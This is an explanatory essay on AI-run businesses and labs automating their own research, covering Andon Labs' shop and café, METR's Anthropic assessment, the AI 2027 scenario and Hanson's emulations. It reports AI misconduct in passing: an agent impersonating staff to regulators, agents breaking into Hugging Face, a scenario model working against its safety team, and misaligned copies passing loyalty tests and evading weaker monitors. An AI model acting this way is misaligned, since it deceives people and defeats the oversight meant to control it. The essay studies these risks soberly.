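Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which the partners switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and gave Claudius customer records, a web browser and a display of each item's cost. They also gave it an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash as its manager, and a colleague that designed merchandise. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare.

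The manager, Cash, had little to do with that. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to go easy on customers, but approved about eight of every nine. Anthropic attributes this to the two running on the same underlying model and so sharing many of the same blind spots. Some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. The trial is direct evidence against the assumption in Cotton-Barratt's history that firms can soon automate their supervision, although it involved a small business selling from a fridge and models that newer ones have since replaced.

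Anthropic had more success when it made Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. This raised prices and made waiting times realistic. The researchers remarked that they had rediscovered bureaucracy. Profits may also have improved because customers had grown tired of haggling.

People still rescued the business regularly. Claudius and Cash were ready to make a contract fixing the price of a large load of onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius offered an employee a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the AI chief executive's name, it accepted one employee's unsupported claim about the votes and announced that a different employee had been elected chief executive. When Anthropic lent the system to the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters talked it into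 giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. Even in good weeks, people restocked the shelves, and Claudius could not pay for anything without checking with a person.

In *TheAgentCompany* (2024), Frank Xu, Yufan Song and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built a simulated software firm and gave AI agents 175 tasks in areas such as programming, finance and personnel, with other AI programs playing their coworkers. The best agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished 24% of the tasks without help, and in a 2025 revision Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 30%. One agent could not find the colleague it was supposed to ask, so it gave another user that colleague's name. These models are now well out of date, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of failure than to what agents can do in late 2026.

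### A shop on Union Street

Andon Labs moved from fridges to a shop in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a company card, $100,000 and the task of opening a shop and making a profit. Luna found contractors, interviewed applicants and hired two sales assistants at $22 to $24 an hour, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on the *New York Times*. It also scheduled nobody to work on opening day, as SFist (2026) reported, and later mistakes in the rota closed the shop for several days. Luna kept ordering candles, and it put on sale 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers that it had bought for the staff bathroom.

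KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop lost about $13,000 in its first weeks. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) excerpts a visiting reporter's account, according to which the balance was $60,000 by September and sales were far below even the fees for running the AI. The true loss may be larger, because the balance may leave out some of the shop's costs. Five months' rent alone comes to $37,500, nearly the whole fall in the balance, and Andon Labs is the legal employer of the assistants.

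How much Luna manages is open to dispute. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, claims that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day on orders, prices and schedules, most of them without human input. Luna refers harder matters to "the Board". But in the case that drew the most publicity, an assistant had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna was no longer applying the attendance policy it had written months before. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that staff at Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

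One of the remaining assistants told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that "it's almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. When Luna tells him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores it to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He calls it a "decent manager" because it is flexible about time off. He can ignore its instructions for now because Luna cannot see much of the shop and depends on him for everything physical.

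Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop except to advertise Andon Labs. The founders say they are looking for where automation fails. A human manager might also lose money selling candles at that rent, and nobody is running the same shop under one for comparison, so it's unclear from the losses how much of the trouble Luna caused.

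Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, run by Mona, an agent that uses Google's Gemini, has had similar problems. It opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of more than $21,000. TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee* reported sales of over $5,700 and less than $5,000 left, with much of the money spent on setting up. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Willison's (2026) *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* quotes the company's report that the baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for such purchases. More seriously, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, which an owner would not discover from the accounts alone.

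Both places were still losing money in September 2026. Andon Labs says each new model has visibly improved them, and it expects them to turn a profit eventually. The vending machines were turning a profit by the end of 2025, but running them doesn't require renting space on a shopping street or paying sales assistants.

### After the founder wins

Altman's bet is over when a company reaches a billion dollars, so the story ends with one person who owns everything and has no staff to pay. That person may not keep the gains for long. If anyone can rent the same AI and the same warehouses, a second founder can copy the business a month later and charge less. The profit would then go to whoever owns something hard to copy, such as the drug, the AI model or a name customers trust.

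Competition would also put pressure on the founder to check less, because reading every contract before it goes out slows her down. In Cotton-Barratt's history, firms with slow-moving leaders closed, and Critch's story has the same pressure. If the founder keeps checking less, her company can reach Stage 4. She would still own it, but she may know no more about the valves than the five directors did.

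A founder who rents AI to do her negotiating, accounting and sales might lose out on any deal without noticing. In April 2026 Anthropic set up a marketplace in which Claude bargained with real money on behalf of 69 employees, who made 186 deals worth about $4,000. *Andon Labs lance Pion* reports that Anthropic ran four versions in parallel and that some did clearly better than others, but that participants could not tell the difference.

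In its account of Project Vend, Anthropic goes further than its chief executive's forecast, warning that more capable AI systems "may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight". Andon Labs built Vending-Bench to measure how close AI is to being able to do this.

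## AI laboratories that automate their own researchers

An AI laboratory differs from other companies that automate because its product can help to build the next version of that product. When the valve distributor automates its purchasing, it sells valves more cheaply, but somebody else still writes next year's purchasing software. A laboratory's agents can write part of the code that trains the next model. That model can then write more of the code, and the one after it may arrive sooner. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), though some writers keep the term for AI that builds its successors with no human help.

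Research may not keep accelerating after a laboratory automates it. Improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so research speeds up only if each new model adds more ability than the next improvement requires.

Laboratories also face fewer obstacles to automation than other firms. Most of their research happens on computers, so automating it doesn't require robots, although data centres still have to be built. They can also use their best models before anyone else does. Rodriguez says in the podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in autumn 2026 Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen.

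### A measure of research speed

The forecast *AI 2027* uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier" to measure how many times faster a laboratory's algorithms improve with AI help than without it. In early 2026 its fictional laboratory, OpenBrain, has a multiplier of 1.5, so it makes as much progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for everything that takes up time, including waiting for experiments to finish.

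"Algorithms" here means methods that get more capability out of the same computing power. The forecasters attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to growth in computing power, which AI researchers don't speed up. If AI researchers multiply the speed of algorithmic progress by m, overall progress runs at about (m + 1)/2 times its old speed. A multiplier of 10 gives 5.5, which the scenario rounds to 5.

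A high multiplier may not last long. Suppose human researchers would halve the cost of training a certain model every year and reach physical limits after five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, AIs would halve the cost every 3.65 days but reach the same limits after 18 to 37 days.

### OpenBrain's staff, month by month

OpenBrain is a few months ahead of its American rivals. To stay ahead of them and China, it trains its models to be especially good at AI research.

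| Date in the story | Multiplier | AI workforce | What the staff do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Agent-1 | Direct the research and hand over coding tasks | 1 to 2 |
| January 2027 | 3 | Agent-2 | Each researcher manages a team of AIs | 2 |
| March 2027 | 4 | 200,000 copies of Agent-3 | Manage the AI coders and choose what to study | 2 |
| June 2027 | 10 | 250,000 copies of Agent-3 | Give high-level feedback and try to keep up | 3 |
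| September 2027 | About 50 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 | Stand to the AIs roughly as a board stands to a company | Close to 4 |

Agent-2 can design and carry out experiments almost as well as the top human experts. Its "research taste", its sense of what to study next and which experiments to run, only matches that of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist. Taste is harder to train because feedback takes longer and there are fewer examples to learn from. OpenBrain therefore keeps its engineers to manage the AIs when Agent-3 surpasses them at coding.

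By June most of the staff can't usefully contribute. Some slow their AI teams down by micromanaging them. When a researcher proposes an idea, the AIs often reply that they tested it three weeks ago and found it unpromising. Yet if OpenBrain removed all its people, research would slow by 50%, because a few of the best researchers still have better judgement than the AIs about what to try, and that judgement directs the work of 250,000 AI copies.

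In September, a single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person. The copies form a "corporation-within-a-corporation" in which a year passes every week. The human staff can barely follow the work, and are employees only in that OpenBrain still pays them.

Employees can still use the informal veto they would hold in an ordinary firm, because a few of them still understand the warning signs. Safety researchers notice signs that Agent-4 is working against them and write a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times* in October. Congress issues subpoenas, and the government joins the company's leaders on an oversight committee. The story then splits into its two endings.

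The forecasters said the 2027 part of the story was roughly their median guess, and that events might move up to five times slower or faster.

### Why so many coders add so little

In March, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, or about 1.5 million working at normal speed. But algorithms improve only four times as fast.

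A general rule called Amdahl's law helps to explain the gap. If AI speeds up a share a of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If coding takes up 75% of a research project, even infinitely fast coding would make the project only four times as fast, because the other 25% takes as long as before. For the project to become 50 times as fast, the work that AI doesn't speed up must have made up no more than 2% of the original project.

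Experiments are the hardest part of research to speed up. A laboratory has to run a new training method on its chips to find out whether it works, so more coders would only lengthen the queue. In June OpenBrain spends 6% of its compute on running the Agent-3 copies and 25% on experiments. Compute keeps growing at its normal rate, so a research progress multiplier that rises from 10 in June to 50 in September requires OpenBrain to learn roughly five times as much from each hour on its chips. AI 2027 attributes this gain to Agent-4 having better research taste than any human. A reader could accept that AI will do all the coding and still doubt this step. A summary page, also titled AI 2027, gives a multiplier of 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for AI that far surpasses people at every mental task.

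### When people lose sight of the work

In *AI 2027*, people lose the ability to check the work well before they lose the ability to contribute. In April 2027, with the multiplier still around 4, people need several days to verify what Agent-3 does in one day, and they already use Agent-2 to help. By September the monitors are copies of Agent-3, which read every line of code but are much less capable than the system they watch.

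Whether people can follow what the models are doing also depends on how the models reason. OpenBrain's models stop reasoning in English and instead pass themselves long strings of numbers, which the scenario calls "neuralese". The forecasters acknowledge that if the first AIs to automate research still reason in mostly honest English, people will notice misaligned goals much more easily and the story will be more hopeful.

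The Decoder summarises three possible futures that Anthropic set out in June 2026. In one, progress levels off, which Anthropic thinks unlikely. In another, AI develops its successors by itself. In the third, which falls between these, people keep choosing the direction while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic believes it is on this path. Each person would answer for the output of 100 to 1,000 workers, so people could set every goal and still never see most of the work. By then, human code review was already the slowest step at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Checking can therefore fall behind much earlier than it does at OpenBrain.

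OpenAI also plans to keep its automated AI researcher under human supervision. Its report *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) gives March 2028 as the target date. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. By October, a slightly different count gave 5.7 agent-days per researcher per calendar day.

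The September report also describes a smaller change. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 because agents now solve many of these problems, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This saves time, but researchers also learn about each other's work at such meetings.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

Most of the figures on automation come from the companies that are doing it. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic's estimate for August was 26%, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic has also said that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company merges.

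According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next steps its models chose in research sessions with the steps humans had chosen. The best model's choice was better than the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. If this result holds up, research taste may be easier to train than the scenario assumed, though choosing one good next step is a much smaller task than deciding what to study for a year.

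In October 2025 OpenAI set a target of building an AI with the ability of a research intern by September 2026. The Information reported this target at the time, along with the 2028 target. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI reported that it had reached the first target. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, which places it at Stage 2. According to the same report, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

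A November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), gives success rates for work that agents finished on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

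Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. If they learned to keep the tasks agents would fail, the success rate would go up even if the agents stayed the same.

Measures of activity rose much faster than measures of results. Agent working time per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October. The median researcher's use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's public prices. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a much smaller change in output. OpenAI's internal version of an index of AI capabilities has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch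 AI measured from late 2024. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, but it doesn't look like an elevenfold change in research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risk. Between August and October 2026 its staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

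Anthropic had set a threshold for itself at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it planned to have better protection against theft of its models and close monitoring of its own AI development. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and it invited METR to examine the claim.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the findings at length. Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused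 this. Its best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by helping people rather than working alone. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the result meant that Anthropic seemed to have already passed its threshold.

The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Some of the gain might therefore reflect Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure and have to rely on METR's judgement.

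METR measured all progress, while the multiplier in *AI 2027* covers only algorithmic progress, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If compute still contributes half of the old pace, as it did before, and AI causes 80% of the extra speed, progress runs at 2.0 times the old pace with AI and would run at 1.2 times without it. Subtracting compute's 0.5 from both leaves 1.5 and 0.7 for algorithms, a multiplier of about 2.1. The same calculation for METR's low and high figures gives 1.4 and 2.8. These are slight underestimates, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period.

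In the scenario, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. The latest version of Agent-1 has raised it to 2 by January 2027, when Agent-2 raises it to 3. Anthropic was therefore roughly on the scenario's schedule in October 2026, though thezvi puts it several months ahead. The scenario's forecasters had found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they predicted. OpenAI's 17%, treated the same way and credited entirely to AI, gives a multiplier of only about 1.3.

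### How much to trust the people who use it

Researchers think AI helps them far more than the results suggest. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. This could be consistent with overall progress only doubling, because by Amdahl's law the whole process becomes twice as fast if AI makes about 55% of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't help with the rest.

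Staff may also be overestimating how much AI helps them. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey estimated that AI doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI sped them up.

Counting code avoids that problem, but the value of a line of code can change. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's effective output, under every economic model he tried. His result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI writes longer code for the same job, or code that nobody needs, the gain is smaller. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree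 with his conclusion.

### What the critics dispute

In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Mythos model might mark the start of one, but warned that it was a single data point and might be strong because of an unusually large amount of training compute. Sceptics explained the apparent acceleration the same way, but METR's finding on compute in November weakened that explanation. Todd has since extrapolated from Anthropic's own figures that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

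That extrapolation assumes the remaining work is as easy to hand over as the first quarter was. OpenAI instead expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. It also says compute may matter more as a limit as other limits ease. When OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. Staff would be expected to give up a smaller share of compute if it were the scarcer resource.

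METR saw no sign that compute, data or a shortage of new ideas would stop the acceleration within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it was not confident in its final assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that assessment.

Critics also doubt that AI can come up with research ideas. OpenAI asked its researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers who worked on pre-training (the first and largest phase of training) had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training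 and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the main ideas. Staff also complained of "AI slop" that needed close checking, though one had no confidence that people would stay better at generating ideas for long.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an outside test by Epoch AI, which gave recent models a research problem that human researchers had already solved in a paper the models had never seen. The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to invent a training method as good as the humans'. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the humans' improvement. The experiment covered a single innovation, and Anthropic's unreleased models may do better. Still, the agents fell far short in the ability that OpenBrain needs to get from 4 to 50.

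Another weakness is the way AI progress is measured. The *AI 2027* forecast rested partly on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. METR earlier estimated that this length doubled every seven months, and *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, discusses its newer estimate that the length has grown much faster since 2024. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Anthropic also argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from companies that can redact it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a think-tank report on an expert workshop, found disagreement over how far the automation could go and described evidence that would help resolve it.

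### Stopping the work

People at the laboratories can still halt automated research. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Between January and September, the time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77%.

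On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure systems after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. According to the September report, the computing power that the training runs under study devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so total use hardly changed. OpenBrain's safety team proposes a similar switch in September 2027, from Agent-4 back to Agent-3, but by then Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily work, including its cybersecurity.

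## Companies staffed by copies of one worker

In June 2027, OpenBrain's 250,000 AI researchers are all copies of one trained model. Any company that could copy its workers would hire, train and manage them differently. Robin Hanson began working out those differences in 1994 by imagining companies that copied people.

### Copying a person

Brain emulation means scanning a human brain in fine detail and building a computer model that responds to any input as that brain would. The conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012) lists three requirements: a lot of fast computing power, a scanner with very fine resolution, and good models of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Nobody would need to understand how the brain thinks. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares this to moving a program to a new type of computer, which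 a programmer can do without knowing how the program works.

The resulting em would remember the original person's life and have her skills and personality, so it could do her job. A second copy would start out identical to the first, but they would diverge as they had different experiences.

### Why wages fall

Hanson's 1994 example is a contract lawyer who has become an em. A lender offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would begin life owing money for its computer and body, but it could earn a contract lawyer's wages. The lawyer agrees if she thinks that life would still be worth living after the repayments. The copy can then accept the same offer, and so can its copies. Each one adds a contract lawyer to the market and pushes the wage down, until it reaches the lowest she will accept. Even if most ems refuse such offers, a large share of all contract lawyers end up as copies of whoever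 will work for least, as long as a few ems are willing and there are too many of them to agree to keep wages up.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) estimates how far wages would fall if human minds could be copied as software, called ems. Once about 1,000 people have become competing ems and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages fall to at most about four times the cost of renting the hardware and its power and cooling. If that cost were $5,000 a year, an em lawyer would earn at most about $20,000. Human lawyers would have to match that price, so Hanson expects people to live on what they own instead of what they earn. He also expects wages to take a larger share of the world's income than before, because the number of workers grows much faster than pay per worker falls.

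The economy also grows very fast. Factories today can make machines quickly, but people take decades to raise and train, and a worker with 1,000 machines produces little more than a worker with 500. If factories could make the workers too, output could double about as quickly as factories could duplicate themselves. The book gives a doubling time of a few weeks. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson's baseline is at least one doubling a month, compared with about one every 15 years now. Two years of monthly doubling would make the economy about 17 million times larger (2^24).

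Hanson bases the estimate on how long factories need to produce their own mass in equipment, and on history, in which the farming economy doubled about every 1,000 years and the industrial one doubles every 15. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which he said Hanson lacked. The historical pattern rests on only three eras (foraging, farming and industry), and the factory estimate assumes that mines and power stations keep up. When a listener asked in 2012 whether such growth would tear society apart, Hanson answered that an economy can only grow as fast as its members can adapt.

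### A few hundred people in almost every job

A firm that can copy anyone has little reason to copy its second-best candidate. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a "clan", and he expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most wages. In 2012 he suggested that the copies would come from about 300 people. In 1994 he thought that the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every job if scanning a brain cost far more than copying the resulting emulation. The people copied would be as exceptional as today's heads of state and Olympic champions. A customer who had never met a particular copy of John would also know how John works from dealing with many other copies.

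Copying also changes how much training is worth paying for. Suppose it costs $300,000 to teach a buyer to recognise a bad relief valve, including two years' salary, a stay at a foundry and a few hundred valves to cut open. The distributor would not pay for this, because one buyer would have to save it more than $300,000 and might leave for a rival. If 1,000 firms each employ a copy of the trained buyer, the training costs $300 a copy. In general, training that costs T and makes each copy worth g more pays for itself once there are T/g copies. If g is $1,000, that takes 300 copies.

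Hanson expects firms to want trainees who vary a lot and workers who vary little. A firm could train ten candidates at $300,000 each, copy only the best one, and still spend $3,000 a copy.

Selling trained workers would then be like selling software, which costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy. The seller has to charge more than the hardware costs to recover the cost of training, so clans might decide centrally how many copies to make. A thief who stole one trained em could copy it and undercut the clans, and Hanson expects ems to fear such theft more than almost anything.

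### A working day in an em firm

Most ems in Hanson's book are "spurs", copies that start work in the morning and are gone by the end of the day. Computational Complexity (2016) describes spurs that work for as little as a few minutes and then have a long retirement on cheap, slow hardware. Spurs cost a third to half as much as workers who need rest and leisure, but the firm loses whatever they learn.

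Hanson imagines 1,000 copies of a plumber setting off each morning on separate two-hour jobs. Afterwards 999 of them end, and the last has the rest of the day off. The surviving plumber remembers working only two hours a day, although the copies together do 2,000 hours of plumbing daily.

Copies created and ended at different times would lose their friends, so Hanson expects firms to copy whole teams, whose members start together and end or retire together. A firm with one good team could have a hundred by the next day.

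Managers would run faster than the people they manage. In the 2012 talk, Hanson described a firm of 341 in which every boss has four subordinates, with 256 workers at the bottom and 64, 16, 4 and finally 1 boss above them. One em running 21 times faster could replace the top 21 bosses. The cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so the firm would save little on hardware, but it would no longer need meetings among those 21. Subordinates could speed up briefly to talk to the fast boss.

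Running workers faster could also fix some of the checking that fails at the distributor. At Stage 2, its buyer skims 400 orders because she has no time to open them. An em buyer running at ten times human speed would have time to open more of them, including the one for the cheap valves, but would need ten times the hardware.

Hanson expects these firms to be larger and better managed than today's, but he also expects clans to favour their own members. Shifting coalitions of clans may dominate a firm's politics and spend a lot of effort on lobbying. A firm staffed by ems is at Stage 4 if ems count as software.

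### One loyal worker, copied

Economists call the conflict between owners' and employees' interests the principal-agent problem. For example, a salesman on commission sells a valve he has doubts about, or a manager leaves a complaint out of her report. Owners spend a lot on supervision, bonuses and audits to limit the problem, but it never goes away entirely.

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) defines a superorganism as a group of related ems (emulated human brains) whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. A firm would save a copy of a worker when she was rested and interested in the task. It would start that copy for each short job and delete it afterwards, which might multiply output several times over. The firm could also test the saved copy's loyalty by staging situations and inspecting its software. Every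 copy made from it would begin with the same loyalties, and the firm would delete each one before experience could change them.

Self-interested ems would object to being deleted, but Shulman argued that competition would favour ems that did not object. If wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a slightly more productive group can outbid everyone else for computers, and the others can no longer afford the hardware they run on. A superorganism could also protect its profits without help from patent courts by limiting how often it copied itself. Shulman also worried that competition might force firms to adopt changes to em minds that raised output but risked insanity or a change of values.

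In the case of the sticking valves, being able to test a worker's loyalty may matter more than the extra output. Among sixty different employees, somebody may refuse to ship the valves, and the owner cannot know in advance who. With a copied worker, the owner could stage the situation once before making any copies. If the worker ships the valves, all her copies will too, and if she refuses, the owner can copy somebody else. A careful owner could use the same test to pick a worker who would refuse, but the staff would then act as a check only because the owner had chosen them to.

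Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that keeping workers' values the same would be more expensive than Shulman assumed. Workers who adapt to different tasks come to value different things, and a firm could spend a lot finding and removing those differences. If it keeps resetting everyone to one version, it loses what they learn, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson thought contracts and property rights could achieve most of the same gains, since an em can agree to the terms of its life before anyone creates it. He was mainly disputing Shulman's claim that superorganisms could grow until one controlled the world. He accepted that workers copied from one intensively trained em would find it somewhat easier to cooperate, which is enough for a single company.

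### Patel's automated firm

Shulman extended his argument to intelligent programs in general in a January 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, worked out a version for companies in *What fully automated firms will look like* (31 January 2025). His essay is about future AI models that can do almost anything a person can, and he says it is not about emulations.

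Much of Patel's account follows Hanson's pattern. A firm that has one AI with the skills of a star engineer can run a million copies of it. The firm can afford to give each copy the equivalent of several doctorates because the cost is spread across all of them. It can also copy small teams that have worked well. Patel's main example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot oversee 200,000 employees himself. Copies of an AI Pichai could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and answer every customer.

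Hanson assumed that nobody could merge two ems once their experiences had diverged. Patel instead imagines a central AI, "mega-Sundar", that sends out specialised copies and then absorbs what they have learned, through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to its own parameters. This AI chief executive would know everything that any part of the company knew, and would also be its most expensive employee. Patel thinks Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for it, because one good strategic decision could be worth billions.

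He expects no principal-agent problem inside such a firm, since every manager would be a version of the same mind. But he expects a worse one between the chief executive and the shareholders, because the chief executive would know everything and the shareholders would know no more than they do now. At the distributor, a single author who had seen every order would write the directors' monthly report.

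Patel also expects the source of profits to change. If any carmaker can copy an engineer as good as Tesla's, skilled staff no longer give Tesla an advantage, but the millions of hours of driving data that trained its software still do.

Patel gave himself a 25% chance of having roughly described how such firms will work. Fitch writes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson put the odds of his book being completely accurate at under one in a thousand. These odds don't show that Patel was more confident, because a rough description is much easier to get right than every detail of a book.

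### What carries over from ems to AI models

| Feature | Ems | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a trained worker | Possible | Possible already |
| Spreading the cost of training over many copies | Possible | Possible already |
| Copies that exist for one task | Spurs do most of the work | Firms can already start an agent for one task |
| Price of labour | Falls towards the cost of hardware, but not below what an em will accept | Falls towards the cost of computing if suppliers compete |
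| Combining what separate copies have learned | Impossible in Hanson's early era | Central to Patel's firm, but unproven at that scale |
| Motives | Inherited from the person scanned | Produced by training, and possibly unlike any person's |

Most of the differences between ems and AI models come from their motives. Hanson could describe em friendships, teams and retirement in detail because ems would be people in most respects, and economists and psychologists know a good deal about people. Applying any of that to an AI model needs further argument. A model also doesn't need a life worth living before it accepts a job, which removes the floor under wages.

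Some critics doubt that ems would stay so human either. According to Computational Complexity, Hanson expected ems to be more rational than people usually are. Caplan argued in another Econlib (2016) post that firms would copy the most docile, robot-like workers they could find, which would make the human detail in Hanson's book out of place. If Caplan is right, ems and AI models differ less than the table suggests.

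Shulman's remedy is riskier with AI models, because a firm knows less about the kind of mind it is copying than it would with a loyal person. A misaligned model that recognised the loyalty test could pass it, and every copy would then share its hidden aim. The copies could cooperate against their owner, as Agent-4's copies do in *AI 2027*, just as easily as Shulman's ems cooperate for theirs.

### Objections

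Nobody has emulated a human brain, and human-level AI now seems likely to arrive before anyone does. Hanson's scenario depends on emulation coming first. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, he said that researchers with at least 20 years in AI typically told him their field had come 5 to 10% of the way to human ability in that time, which implies two to four centuries in total. The book therefore assumes that ordinary AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems appear. That assumption looks badly out of date now that Claude writes most of the code Anthropic merges. The book's forecasts about clans and em cities no longer hold, but its arguments about training costs and copied teams do, because they require only that a firm can copy a skilled worker.

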